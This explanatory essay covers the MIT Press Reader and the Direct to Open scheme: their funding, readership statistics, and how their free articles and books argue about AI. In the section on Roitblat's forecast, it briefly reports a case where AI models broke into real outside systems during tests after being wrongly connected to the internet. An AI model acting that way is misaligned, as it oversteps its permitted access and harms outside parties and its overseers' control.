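# The MIT Press Reader, Direct to Open and the public debate about AI

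## The MIT Press, its free magazine and its open-access books

The MIT Press is the nonprofit publishing house of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It dates from 1962 and is one of the largest university presses in the world. Artificial intelligence is an established subject on its list, along with cognitive science, economics, architecture and art. Most of its books cost money, but it offers some work free, mainly through the MIT Press Reader, an online magazine of book excerpts, interviews and essays, and through Direct to Open (D2O). Under D2O, libraries jointly pay for the press's new scholarly books so that anyone can read them free online, which publishers call open access.

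The press publishes both scholarly and trade books, and this division determines what each route can offer. *MIT Press Open Monograph Model* (Crow, 2021), which set out D2O's design, defined scholarly (or "professional") books as original research meant mainly for specialists, and trade books as works that synthesize earlier research for a more general audience. At that time the press published 90 to 100 specialist monographs a year, about 30 percent of its roughly 300 new titles. D2O covers only scholarly books, so it cannot open most of the AI books that a general reader might pick up. Those written for the public, whether by a journalist or a computer scientist, are trade books and stay outside the scheme however many libraries pay.

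The distinction between monographs and trade books is largely financial. Scholarly monographs sell badly. Average print runs at the press fell from 1,500 copies to fewer than 500 in a decade, according to Crow, and libraries supplied about 85 percent of the books' revenue. A publisher that asks those libraries to pay in advance and then gives the book away therefore risks few other sales. Trade books are presumably different, since they depend much more on individual buyers, whose spending library fees would also have to replace.

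### The Reader

In 2019 the press launched The MIT Press Reader, a free, nonprofit magazine for a general audience, with a monthly newsletter. The magazine draws on the press's whole catalogue, and one of its stated aims is "to revisit overlooked passages", so an excerpt need not come from a new or scholarly book. The Reader can publish a chapter from a trade book on AI, although D2O could never make the book itself open access. Anyone who wants the rest of the argument has to buy or borrow the book.

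It is harder to establish how a book becomes an excerpt. The magazine's About page lists Anar Badalov and Jon Skolnik, without job titles, as contacts for other publishers. It has no information on who chooses the passages, whether authors or publicists propose them, or how much the text changes between the book and the magazine. This makes it difficult to infer a slant from a run of similar articles about AI, which could equally reflect an editor's taste, the catalogue, or which authors happened to agree.

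Other outlets republish some of the Reader's articles. Its list of these partners includes Smithsonian Magazine, Scientific American, Slate, Time and BBC Future, and its home page adds Nautilus. Several of these have far more general readers than a university press could expect on its own site. The lists have no counts or dates, so they don't show how often articles are republished.

### How Direct to Open works

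The press launched D2O in March 2021, after two years of development with a grant from the Arcadia Fund, a charitable foundation. Each year, before that year's books come out, the press invites libraries to commit to paying a fee by a fixed deadline. *Exploring Open Access Monographs* (Rall, 2025), a librarian's guide to the scheme, described three options: about 50 titles in the humanities and social sciences; about 30 in science, technology, art and design; or the complete collection of about 80. A book on AI can be in either subject collection, depending on whether it is about algorithms or their effects on society.

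Fees rise with the size of the library's institution, the degrees it grants and its budget. In the schedule Crow drew up for the first year, a small American two-year college would pay $1,555 for both collections and a large research university $5,965. Inside Higher Ed reported in 2024 that the largest libraries paid roughly $83 per open title and the smallest about $21.

After the deadline, the press adds up the commitments. If a collection has reached its financial threshold, the press makes every title in it permanently open as soon as it is published. Otherwise, all of the collection's titles stay closed. In Crow's design, surplus money for one collection also goes towards the other, which makes it more likely that both open. The press chose not to open books one at a time. An all-or-nothing rule lets it return to ordinary sales in a year when the offer fails, and avoids arguments with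 libraries over which titles deserved the money. As a side effect, nobody at the press picks particular AI monographs to be free, and the editorial choice comes earlier, when the press decides what to publish.

The terms for a cycle that misses its threshold have changed. Under the 2021 design, the press released libraries from their fees and still gave them a year's access to older books. Inside Higher Ed likewise described a refund. For 2026, *CRL and NERL Renew Partnership with MIT Press to Expand Open Access* (Haddad-Null, 2025), written for an American library consortium, describes terms closer to a purchase. If the threshold is missed, libraries keep permanent access to the collections they supported, and everyone else has to buy the books in the ordinary way.

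If enough other libraries pay, a library that contributes nothing still gets access to the same new books. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and Crow designed the scheme to address it, mainly by offering benefits that only paying libraries receive. These are temporary access to about 2,500 backlist titles, which otherwise stay behind a paywall, and discounts on the press's trade books. Illinois State University cited the backlist access when explaining why its library pays for the complete collection. For a library that already buys many MIT Press books, the fee may replace money it would have spent anyway.

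That incentive works only if the backlist stays closed. Crow said the press decided to open no more older titles while it worked out the design, because they were its leverage. Someone without access to a paying library can therefore read a new monograph on AI for free but may have to pay for the twenty-year-old one it disputes.

Crow also considered how long the incentive would last. If *N* open titles join 2,500 closed ones, the open share is *N* / (2,500 + *N*). At 90 new books a year, it reaches a third after 13.9 years, when *N* is 1,250, and half after 27.8 years. Crow concluded that the benefit would last well beyond a decade. Counting titles seems to overstate how long the incentive will stay strong, though. If every year's monographs open from 2022 on, the closed part of the archive gets no new books, and by the early 2030s everything in it will be about ten years old or more. In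 Crow's figures for online use in 2020, 54 percent of titles up to five years old were in the most-used quarter, compared with only 11 percent of those over ten. About a third of the older books were still in the upper half, so the incentive will not vanish, but it will probably weaken sooner than the title count suggests.

Crow's second answer was to set the threshold high. If an offer needs only 80 percent of the target group, each library can reasonably hope to be in the other 20 percent, whereas at 98 percent each should see that its own fee matters. But Crow expected about 480 participating libraries, so a 98 percent threshold would still let nine stay out, and any library could hope to be one of them. An offer with such a high threshold would also fail easily.

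As a third device, the press makes the offer mostly through consortia, groups of libraries that negotiate together. The theory is that librarians who deal with each other every year are less willing to leave their colleagues to pay. Crow distinguished real free riders from libraries that would use the books too little to justify a fee, and thought a consortium could tell the two apart better than the press could.

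D2O is the only route to open access that aims to cover MIT Press's whole scholarly list, but individual books also become free in other ways. The press put William J. Mitchell's *City of Bits* online in 1995, long before D2O existed. Grants can also pay for particular titles. UKSG (2020), a British association for scholarly communication, reported the first open monographs on the press's platform, which the Arcadia Fund had supported. By late 2021 there were 37 of them. The press also runs MIT Open Publishing Services, or MITops, which MIT Press' *About our OA program* described as a "rapid, open, community publishing program".

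### The 2026 and 2027 cycles

The press opened its full scholarly list in each of the first four cycles, though it did the first in stages. By November 2021 over 160 libraries had committed, half of a three-year target, and Price (2021) reported in *Direct to Open Enables MIT Press to Publish Its Full List* that the press would therefore open its spring 2022 books. By July 2022 the press had enough support to open all 80 of the year's titles, MIT News announced. Crow had planned for a slow start, with one break-even scenario at 60 percent participation in 2022 and full participation only in 2025.

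The 2023 list also became open access, although Amy Harris, the press's senior manager for library relations and sales, told infoDOCKET that "success was not guaranteed". Direct to Open then raised full funding for 79 books in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025. Rall reported that by October 2025 it had made 320 books open access with money from 407 libraries and 13 consortia.

Direct to Open took on partners for the first time in 2026. Duke University Press offered about 20 new titles a year in the humanities and social sciences, with exclusive access to 250 older titles as an incentive. Goldsmiths Press in London offered four new titles. The deadline was November 30, 2025, and each collection had its own threshold.

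On March 5, 2026, Duke University Press announced on its page *Direct to Open (D2O)* that it had not met its goal and that 11 spring titles would be available only to subscribers to the collection. They included Michael Goldman's *Hidden Empire of Finance* and Ian Carrillo's *The Business of Racism*. Duke moved the deadline to April 30 and promised to open nine autumn titles if the money arrived by then. The notice does not include the outcome for those nine. Duke had planned to offer titles through 2028, but it told libraries in its price and product update that it "will not be participating" in the scheme for 2027.

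The MIT Press's own result can't be inferred from Duke's. The thresholds are separate, so Duke's collection could fail while both of the MIT Press's opened. The MIT Press also had some money already secured. MIT News' *MIT Press' Direct to Open opens access to over 80 new monographs* reported three-year commitments from the Big Ten Academic Alliance and from Florida's public colleges and universities. A British contract listed on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, is worth about £250,000 before tax and runs from July 2025 to July 2028. These commitments make a complete collapse unlikely, but they are only part of what a full cycle needs. It is unclear whether the two collections reached their thresholds for 2026.

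An open book with 2026 on its title page does not settle the matter either, because it may belong to the collection that libraries funded for 2025. UNB Libraries' catalogue of the *MIT Press Direct to Open 2025 Complete Monographs* includes Daniel Chiu Suarez's *Biologists Unite*, which is dated 2026. The 2027 cycle is just as uncertain, except that Duke has withdrawn. If its deadline fell at the end of November again, the press would hardly have finished counting by early December 2026.

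### Doubts about whether it can last

Roger Schonfeld, then a vice president at the research organisation Ithaka, raised the most basic worry with Inside Higher Ed in 2024, which was that a scheme like this limits income. Once the threshold is met and the books are free, Schonfeld asked, who would say "It's free but I still want to subscribe because it's so valuable?" Most publishers need a surplus to reinvest, and D2O is not built to produce one. Harris did not really dispute this, and called the programme "altruistic and potentially idealistic". The press prices the scheme below market value, covers the gap from print sales and other income, raises fees with inflation, and as a nonprofit aims to break even. Crow had also acknowledged in the paper that the financial target would replace lost library sales but not cover the full direct cost of publishing the books.

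Rick Anderson, a librarian at Brigham Young University, told the same outlet that librarians may care a great deal about open access and still be unable to fund every project, and that most of their users want journal articles more than monographs. D2O also has many competitors for that money. Jisc's *Routes to open access* lists it among at least fifteen agreements for open books that British university libraries can support.

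*Launching an Open Access Model for Books* (Harris, 2022) had already described a related difficulty with sales. Libraries renew journal subscriptions every year almost by habit but judge books one at a time, and the librarian who believes in open access often has a separate budget from the one who buys books. Crow defended the fees as small, at less than 1 percent of what most kinds of institution spend on journals and other serials. For the smallest colleges, the share was as high as 3.8 percent.

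Schonfeld also doubted that other presses could copy the model, because many lack a digital platform or a sales team large enough to approach hundreds of libraries. Duke's attempt is the closest test of this, and it suggests that logistics are not the only obstacle. Duke joined an existing scheme, and its page sent interested libraries to the MIT Press's own library relations team, but it still fell short. One possible explanation is that 250 older titles are a much weaker reason to pay than 2,500. Another is that Duke was asking for money in its first year, when Crow had thought any new offer was most likely to fail. In *Spotlighting Open Access Journals* (2026), an October post about its journals, Duke University Press wrote that making research free "must also be sustainable" for the people and institutions that produce it, and reaffirmed its support for a range of open-access models.

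## What download and citation figures show about readership

The MIT Press has twice compared its D2O books with paywalled books. In May 2024, when libraries had funded 240 books, it announced that its open titles in the humanities and social sciences got on average 3.75 times as much use as their paywalled counterparts, and 21 percent more citations. Open titles in science, technology, art and design got 2.67 times the use and 15 percent more citations. By March 2025, the number of funded books had reached 320 and the advantage was much smaller. *MIT Press Publishes 2025 Direct to Open (D2O) Impact Report* (Price, 2025) reproduces the new figures, which were 2.26 times the use and 8 percent more citations for the humanities and social sciences, and 1.6 times the use and 5 percent more citations for science, technology, art and design.

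The press didn't explain the fall when it announced the 2025 figures, and it doesn't seem to have published a 2026 report. Total downloads were still growing, from 483,623 in the first report to 705,000 by February 2025. The multiple may have fallen because a few popular books greatly raised the early figures and then counted for less as more ordinary books were added. A change in the closed books used for comparison seems at least as likely, since the multiple fell by 40 percent in both subject groups, which would be something of a coincidence if individual books were responsible.

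It is unclear which books the "non-open counterparts" are. D2O opened every scholarly book on the press's lists from 2022 to 2025, so hardly any closed monographs are the same age. The counterparts must be older monographs or other kinds of books, such as trade books or textbooks. Age alone could raise or lower the result, because older books have had more time to collect citations, but people use recent books much more, as Crow's figures for 2020 showed.

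The citation advantage is also small in absolute terms. D2O books had almost 1,100 academic citations by January 2024, according to MIT News' *MIT Press's Direct to Open opens access to full list of 2024* (2024). The same article gives a total of almost 425,000 reads and an average of 2,694 per title, which implies about 158 books, or about seven citations per book. Even an advantage of 21 percent would therefore amount to roughly one extra citation per book.

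### Controlled comparisons

A fairer test would compare books that are alike except that some are free. Ronald Snijder ran one at Amsterdam University Press, dividing 400 of its titles into four sets of 100. For nine months, readers could open the first set in full in Google Book Search, the second in the press's own online repository, and the third in both. The fourth set stayed closed as a control group. In *Discussion conclusions and limitations*, his account of the results, Snijder explained that he balanced the sets by publication year, subject, print run and language.

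The open books got significantly more visits and page views, but Snijder found no effect on citations or sales. Nearly all the activity was on Google, where titles averaged 90 visits a month, compared with 4 page views in the repository. Where a free book is hosted may therefore greatly affect how many people find it.

Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, questioned Snijder's odd finding that books available in one place did better than books available in both. A few titles are downloaded far more than the rest, which can distort the results of the kind of statistical test Snijder used. When Davis (2010) transformed the data to correct for this and reran the analysis, the odd result disappeared, but there was still no effect on sales or citations.

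Nine months is too short to test citations, because academics take years to write the books in which they cite each other. Snijder acknowledged this, and also that no field had more than about 20 titles in the experiment. In his later doctoral research, summarised in Leiden University's *Open access books attract many more readers and slightly more citations* (2019), open books got about 10 percent more citations than closed books on similar subjects. The MIT Press's 2025 figures of 5 and 8 percent are fairly close to this, which makes them easier to believe than the earlier 21 percent.

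Estimates of use vary much more. In *The impact of open access (OA) on eBook usage*, Welmers and Watson compared 99 books from 2020 and 2021 that were open from publication with 291 closed ones at Taylor & Francis, a commercial academic publisher. They matched most of the open books with three closed books from the same subject area, and kept type and publication date as close as they could. They reported that the open books had 14 times as many views and downloads in their first 12 months. The open books also had readers at about 100 institutions on average, compared with 25 for the closed ones. Books that became open only after publication were used three times as much as closed books over four years.

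The Taylor & Francis study had a matched control group, which the MIT Press lacks, but the books it opened were selected, probably often because a funder would pay, and may have been ones that would have done well anyway. D2O avoids this problem by opening the whole scholarly list. The MIT Press could make up for its lack of a control group by comparing first-year figures for its 2022 monographs with those for its last closed ones. It would help if someone independent did the comparison, because both publishers want more open-access funding and so have reason to prefer a large number.

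### How many readers a book gets

In its 2024 report, the press gave an average of 3,061 downloads per title. This again implies a count of about 158 books, roughly the output of D2O's first two years. Dividing by all 240 funded titles would give 2,015, but many of those had not been published yet. For 2025, the 705,000 reads average about 2,200 per book over 320 funded titles, or about 2,900 over the 240 from the first three years. The higher estimate is better because most of the 2025 list had not appeared by February.

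A few books account for much of the total. The MIT Press (2023) listed 37,140, 17,154, 13,013, 12,877 and 10,819 downloads for its five most popular D2O titles, together a quarter of the 359,000 reads that about 160 books had received by then. The mean was about 2,240 reads per book, or about 2,020 without the top title and 1,730 without the top five. The top title is probably *Active Inference*, by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston, which is about a theory of mind, brain and behaviour. It comes first in both of the press's later lists of popular titles, which are not in alphabetical order.

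A median, the figure for the book in the middle of the ranking, would not depend on how far *Active Inference* led the other titles. The press announced averages but no median, though its other figures put some limit on how many reads a typical book gets. By January 2024 nine titles had passed 10,000 reads. The five from the 2023 list must be among them, so the nine had at least 131,000 of the 425,000 reads. The other 149 or so therefore averaged less than 2,000 each, and the median is probably lower still.

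Three of the nine have an obvious connection with AI. Elena Esposito's *Artificial Communication*, subtitled "How Algorithms Produce Social Intelligence", is the closest to a book about AI's place in society. *Cognitive Robotics* is an edited volume about robots, and *Computational Thinking Education in K–12* is about schools, with "Artificial Intelligence Literacy" in its subtitle. Of the other six, *Active Inference*, *Movement Matters* and *The Entangled Brain* are about the mind and brain, *Discard Studies* is about waste, *Social Engineering* is about manipulative communication, and *Sheaf Theory through Examples* is about mathematics. Judging by their titles, none of the nine is mainly about the dangers of AI. The D2O total is therefore poor evidence of an audience for arguments about AI ethics or risk, since most of the reading it measures was probably about something else.

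Some of the press's free work on AI is also missing from that total. Its 2023 list of top open textbooks included *Fairness and Machine Learning* and *Understanding Deep Learning*, both outside D2O, without download counts. The MIT Press (2025) reported that more than a third of MIT undergraduates now use a set of case studies on the social and ethical responsibilities of computing, which it publishes through MITops. That is a large readership at one university, though courses presumably assign much of this reading.

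It is also unclear what counts as a read. The press seems to use "reads" and "downloads" to mean the same thing, since the nine books that had passed 10,000 reads in January 2024 were the nine it listed in May as having over 10,000 downloads. In an undated impact report from about 2023, however, the MIT Press measured use of its whole online platform in chapter downloads, and counted over a million in 2022. If it counts D2O downloads the same way, one person downloading all of a ten-chapter book adds ten to the total. An average of 3,061 could then mean that as few as 300 people read the whole book, or that many more read a chapter each. The press contrasted its average with print runs that are "often in the low hundreds", but much of that contrast would disappear if only about 300 people read each book.

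People may download a complete book and never read it. The Scholarly Kitchen (2013), a blog about academic publishing, made this point about another of Snijder's studies, noting that downloads go up "whether they are read or not". Writing about his experiment, Snijder cautioned that 78 visits to a book could not be taken as 78 new readers, because some people come back. But one print copy in a library can have dozens of readers, and people can pass on a free PDF without the publisher knowing.

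### Who and where the readers are

The press published downloads by country in both reports. The newer figures are from *The MIT Press、D2O Impact Report 2025を公開* (2025), a summary by Kinokuniya, the press's distributor in Japan.

| Country | 2024 report | 2025 report | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 140,560 | 205,958 | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 39,883 | 55,714 | 40% |
| Canada | 29,886 | 42,783 | 43% |
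| Germany | 32,183 | 39,947 | 24% |
| India | 11,972 | 18,254 | 52% |
| Japan | 14,957 | 18,049 | 21% |
| China | 14,809 | 18,013 | 22% |
| Italy | 13,563 | 17,997 | 33% |
| Australia | 12,235 | 17,566 | 44% |
| Spain | 12,881 | 15,615 | 21% |

The United States accounted for 29 percent of downloads in both reports. India rose from tenth place to fifth, but still had less than 3 percent of downloads. Janaki Srinivasan, who teaches in Bangalore and wrote a D2O book about India, told the MIT Press that its books are "prohibitively expensive" there and that several people she met had read the open edition of her book. Countries outside the top ten accounted for about a third of downloads in the first report and slightly more in the second.

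Open access can help readers in developing countries even when most readers are in rich ones. In another nine-month experiment, which infoDOCKET summarised, Snijder tracked 180 books, including a control group of 43 with restricted access. Developed countries accounted for 73 percent of online use, but open access also increased use in developing countries. The D2O figures don't include a comparison group of closed books, so we can't tell how much of the Indian or Chinese readership is due to the scheme.

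Country figures can be unreliable too. Open Book Publishers (2025), whose books are all open access, put North America's share of its readership at 41.17 percent in its *Annual Report 2025*, but put the United States' share at 51.52 percent. The two breakdowns can't both describe the same set of readers.

Whether the readers are academics is a separate question that matters more for public debate. When the MIT Press released its 2024 figures, it claimed that open monographs are better at reaching audiences beyond universities, but none of the statistics it listed separates academics from other readers. Its main evidence was testimony from authors. In the report, which ran as sponsored content in Library Journal, Elizabeth Reddy described recognition from government agencies including the US Geological Survey. Elizabeth Carpenter-Song, who wrote about homelessness in rural New England, told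 the MIT Press that clinical and social services had used the open edition. These accounts are specific and plausible, but the MIT Press chose them for promotion. The readers they describe also had professional reasons to look for the books, so they may not be typical of the general public.

Snijder's doctoral research has the most direct estimate. Almost 45 percent of the downloads he examined did not come from an academic organisation, Leiden University reported. The figure doesn't measure how many readers were non-academics, since a professor working at home or a student reading on a phone may well count as outside the university. It also covers different books from those in D2O, and it is unclear whether it would apply to them.

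Sales are less direct evidence of readership. Snijder again found little effect on print sales, and suspected this was because many online readers are students or interested people outside universities, while buyers want the books for academic work or a library. The Scholarly Kitchen offered another explanation, that most university libraries buy from academic presses automatically under standing plans, so a free PDF would not affect those sales whoever was reading it. Unchanged sales are therefore weak evidence that open books reach a new audience.

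### The Reader's audience

Snijder also stressed that making a book free does not automatically bring it readers. Most people rely on a filter to find what to read, such as a library catalogue, social media, a specialist website or a well-known blog. The MIT Press Reader can be that filter for the press's own books. A short excerpt takes much less effort to read than a monograph, so the Reader's audience is probably larger and less academic.

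Few public figures exist for the MIT Press Reader's audience. In an undated impact report, the MIT Press put it at "more than four million readers per year", without explaining how it counted them. Taken at face value, this is over fifteen times the use of all D2O books together, which averaged roughly 230,000 reads a year from 2022 to early 2025. But the units are very different. If the press counted visits, the figure could include the same person many times, as well as people who left after reading the headline.

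The press's 2025 impact report gives a figure of 4.5 million annual web visits, 65 percent of them international, but does not separate the magazine from the catalogue or the shop. If that total includes the Reader, four million readers would leave surprisingly little traffic for everything else. The two figures may cover different sites, or the Reader's audience may have shrunk between the two counts. Neither figure is likely to include people who came across a Reader article in Smithsonian Magazine or on another partner's site, and neither is broken down by subject to show how many people read the articles on AI.

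## What the free articles and open books say about AI

One way to judge the press's free work on AI is to sort it by type of argument, and five classes cover most of it. Present-harm arguments are about damage AI does now, such as bias, surveillance, lost work or concentrated power. Capability scepticism is the view that AI systems lack important human abilities, or will lack them for a long time. Catastrophic-risk arguments hold that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a very large disaster. The last two classes are arguments for AI's benefits and work that mainly explains the technology and its history.

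One text can fit several classes. David Weinberger's Reader article on education, for example, concedes in its summary that AI is "ruining essay writing" as a teaching tool, but recommends conversations with AI as a way to learn reasoning. Its main class is therefore the case for benefits, and its second is present harm.

### The Reader's articles

The MIT Press Reader has 20 articles tagged "AI" from January 2021 to June 2026. The table lists each under one main class.

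| Main class | Authors | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Present-harm argument | Barassi, Lane, Downey, De Kai | 4 |
| Capability scepticism | Roitblat, Holyoak, Littman, Moro | 4 |
| Catastrophic-risk argument | none | 0 |
| Case for benefits | Bakker, Oppenheimer, Weinberger, Cann | 4 |
| Explanation or history | Sisto, Truitt, Bown, Epstein, Chess, Bratton, McCray, Xia Jia | 8 |

This sorting is rough and mostly based on summaries of a sentence or two. Some pieces are easy to place, such as Veronica Barassi's on children whose data companies and governments collect from before birth, and Candi K. Cann's on robots that help care for old people in Korea and Japan. Julia Lane's article is harder to place because she proposed a national data centre to measure AI's effect on jobs, whether good or bad. Oliver Bown's objection to the word "hallucination" for a language model's false statements is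 partly an explanation and partly a sceptical point about what such models do. Xia Jia's story, about a science-fiction writer who can no longer write about AI, doesn't really fit any category.

If every doubtful article moved to its second-choice class, present harm and capability scepticism might each gain two or three articles. Catastrophic risk would gain at most one, De Kai's article on machine morality. In an extract on the Genetic Literacy Project, a site that republishes science writing, De Kai tells readers to worry less about "AI overlords" than about a polarised and heavily armed humanity destroying itself. De Kai may be closer to the usual worry about control than the extract suggests, since in an endorsement in the MIT Press catalogue for spring 2026 Geoffrey Hinton singles out De Kai's idea "that we have already lost our autonomy".

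Two other articles mention catastrophe as a belief held in the technology industry. Greg Epstein compared the industry's fixation on AI to a religion, with "threats of damnation", and Shira Chess asked whether its leaders think they are building a saviour or a "world-eating leviathan". Comparing a belief to religion may explain its appeal, but doesn't show whether it is true. Someone who knew the debate only through these summaries would have little idea why some AI researchers take the danger seriously.

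The tag also misses relevant work. Thomas Moynihan's Reader article on when people first began to think about human extinction counts "malicious AI" among the ways we might die, but it isn't among the 20. Although AI is only one of the dangers it mentions, the article is the clearest case in the Reader of an author taking extinction by AI seriously.

The Reader has published on AI unevenly. After Epstein's article in November 2024, it published nothing with the tag for almost a year. Nine of the 20 articles then appeared between November 17, 2025 and June 11, 2026. The Reader was publishing about two articles a week in June 2026, and its early August dates fit that pace. At that rate, it would have published about 60 articles over those seven months, and roughly 15 percent of them would have been about AI. This estimate assumes that a few summer dates are typical of the whole period.

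The more recent articles are also more favourable to AI. Three of the last nine argue for its benefits, compared with one of the earlier 11. The number arguing that AI is already causing harm fell from three to one, as did the number doubting its capabilities. These numbers are too small to show a change of policy.

### Roitblat's case against a runaway revolution

The most direct statement about catastrophic risk in the 20 articles is a denial by the data scientist Herbert Roitblat. In the second paragraph of *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, which the Reader published in October 2021, he wrote that machines would not bring about a runaway revolution or the end of human existence: "There will be no robo-apocalypse." The article was adapted from his book *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (Roitblat, 2020), which reviews the main approaches to AI, from hand-written rules to neural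 networks. The book asks what would have to be added to them to produce general intelligence, the ability to handle the full range of problems that people can.

His argument depends on a distinction between path problems and insight problems. In a path problem, such as a game of chess, the solver has a starting position, a goal and a set of permitted moves, and can usually tell whether a move brings the goal closer. In an insight problem, which lacks this structure, the solver has to find a new way to represent the problem and may seem to make no progress until the answer suddenly becomes obvious.

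One of Roitblat's examples is the old puzzle of Königsberg, a city with four areas of land joined by seven bridges. The puzzle is whether a walk can cross every bridge exactly once. Trying one route after another is tedious. The insight is to count the bridges that touch each area. Someone who passes through an area uses one bridge to enter and another to leave, so every area needs an even number of bridges, except the ones where the walk starts and ends. All four areas have an odd number, so there is no such walk.

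Roitblat thinks machine learning can solve only path problems, because people have already done the part that takes insight. TechTalks' *Why AI can't solve unknown problems* (2021), a review of the book, quotes his description of a learning system as three sets of numbers, which represent the inputs, the outputs and the model itself. Training adjusts the numbers in the model, but a designer has already decided what all the numbers stand for. Roitblat applies the same argument to deep learning, which engineers often credit with finding its own representations. In his view, people choose the structure of the network, and that structure determines which representations it can find.

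The article also describes ways people are irrational. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 percent of participants chose a treatment that would save 200 of 600 people, but only 22 percent chose it when told that 400 would die. Roitblat calls such deviations from logic "essential features that enable human intelligence". The experiment shows that people reason inconsistently, but it isn't evidence that a machine would have to do the same to have insights.

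A larger problem is that these premises do not establish the forecast. The article ends by claiming only that computers will lag behind people "for some time" in creativity and common sense, which does not rule out a runaway revolution later. Roitblat also does not explain why a machine would need human creativity to be dangerous.

Roitblat (2025) supplied part of the missing step four years later. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* listed 17 things that people contribute to a generative AI system, including its training data, its architecture, the choice of problem and the prompt. It listed one contribution by the machine, the adjustment of parameters. Roitblat called this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and concluded that models with so much of it cannot be autonomous or escape control. He also made a more testable prediction, that such models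 can repeat insights found on the web but cannot solve an insight problem "for which there is no known answer".

"LLMs can't jump", a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument. As Leslie summarised it in the newsletter The Ruffian, language models can find patterns and work through long chains of logic but cannot make the sudden creative leap behind a scientific breakthrough.

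By late 2026 Roitblat's prediction had failed. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems. The researcher Sophie Huiberts called them the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). One solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which had no published answer for a model to repeat. The conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

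Roitblat could reply that mathematics is well structured because it has clear rules for checking proofs. But the Königsberg bridge problem is also a mathematical question that somebody else had stated precisely, and its solution is also a proof. If solving it takes insight, it is hard to see why solving a problem that had defeated specialists for decades would not.

His better reply is that a system's success doesn't show how it succeeded. A model may pass a test because the answers were in its training data, and inferring general intelligence from the score would then be a fallacy. This is a good reason to be careful with benchmarks, but a much weaker reason to doubt the forecast, because a machine that could improve itself or resist control would be just as dangerous if it did so by some unintelligent method.

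The claim about dependence has held up only in part. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. People still chose the tasks, but AI was doing some of the AI-building work that Roitblat had counted as human. Dependence also turned out to be a poor guarantee of control. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a human error had connected them to the internet. People had trained these models and set their tasks but didn't get the behaviour they intended.

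None of this is a runaway revolution, and Roitblat may still be right that there won't be one, but his reasons for ruling it out are much weaker than they were in 2021.

Roitblat's forecast seems to have been repeated more widely than his reasoning. The Genetic Literacy Project put "There will be no robo-apocalypse" in its headline and began its extract with the sentence about runaway revolutions. Mind Matters' *Great Ideas Can Come From the “Quirks” of Human Intelligence* (2021) quoted the article at length, mostly on insight, and added that Roitblat was not expecting the robo-apocalypse "any time soon". Mind Matters had its own reasons to like the argument, since it belongs to a centre that promotes belief in "human exceptionalism". Roitblat's view of machines was less fixed than either version suggests. He told TechTalks that the flaws of AI tend to come from its creators, are not inherent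 in computation, and should diminish over time.

### Littman on programming

Michael Littman's article of November 2023 expresses milder scepticism about what AI can do. Generative AI had raised the hope that anyone who can write could also write programs, but "It's not so simple," according to the article's summary in The MIT Press Reader.

AI has since become far better at programming. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Littman's 2023 caution would now be badly out of date as a general prediction about what AI could write, but it holds up better as a point about people who have never programmed. Sumner's project had an expert in charge, and the old program already showed in detail what the new one should do. People who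 have never programmed have neither advantage, and still have to work out exactly what they want and notice when they haven't got it.

### AI in the open books

AI is much less prominent in Direct to Open. UNB Libraries lists 79 books in the 2025 collection, and only two have AI in their titles: Derek Leben's *AI Fairness* and Joshua Gans's *The Microeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*. The titles of two edited volumes, *How That Robot Made Me Feel* and *Robophilosophy*, refer to robots. Together, the four books make up 5 percent of the list.

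Leben's book is an argument about the present harms of AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a prison sentence. Researchers have proposed several statistical measures of fairness for such systems, but in most realistic conditions no system can satisfy all of them.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 50 in group A would repay but only 20 in group B. The bank's model approves 50 people from A, of whom 40 repay, and 20 from B, of whom 16 repay. In both groups, 80 percent of approved borrowers repay and 80 percent of those who would repay get a loan, so the model treats the groups equally by two measures. But it approves 20 percent of the people in A who wouldn't repay (10 of 50), compared with 5 percent in B (4 of 80). As long as the model makes mistakes and the groups repay at different rates, the bank cannot make all three figures equal, so it has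 to decide which kind of equality matters most. Leben argues that this is a question of justice that can't be answered with statistics, and bases his answer on the political philosophy of John Rawls.

Gans approaches AI as an economist, and the book is mainly explanation. It starts from the idea that AI makes prediction cheaper, which Gans had developed with Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb in *Prediction Machines* (2018). When the price of something falls, people use more of it, and the things they use with it become more valuable. A bank that can cheaply predict who will repay still has to judge how bad it is to refuse a good customer or lend to a bad one. Cheaper prediction therefore makes that judgement more valuable, as well as data. On this view, whether a worker gains or loses from AI depends on how much of the job is prediction and how much is judgement. This is useful for thinking about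 AI that informs a decision, but it seems less suited to AI agents that carry out whole projects.

Counting titles misses some relevant books. Keith Holyoak, who wrote the Reader's article on AI and poetry, also has a book in the 2025 collection at UNB Libraries, *The Human Edge*, whose title and subtitle don't mention machines. It is about analogy, the ability to see that blindness relates to sight much as poverty relates to wealth. In *Have humans lost their analogical edge?*, Holyoak (2025) introduced the subject to psychologists with a question that machines have made pressing.

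The lists for other years have even less about AI. None of the first 50 titles, alphabetically, in UNB Libraries' *MIT Press Direct to Open 2023 Complete Monographs* mentions AI. The closest are *Living with Algorithms*, *Algorithmic Rights and Protections for Children* and *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, which is about a technical method for training AI systems. Most of these books must have been under way before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the delay in academic publishing could explain the lack of AI titles.

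Delay is a less convincing explanation for the scarcity of AI books in 2026. The MIT Press's spring catalogue lists 36 D2O titles, and the closest to a book on AI is *Embodied Intelligence*, a collection on "Natural, Artificial, and Hybrid Systems". Andrew Lison's *100% Utilization* is partly about automation and employment, and a volume on the philosopher Daniel Dennett applies a concept from AI to questions in science. AI would be a major subject of that year's collection only if the autumn list had unusually many books on it.

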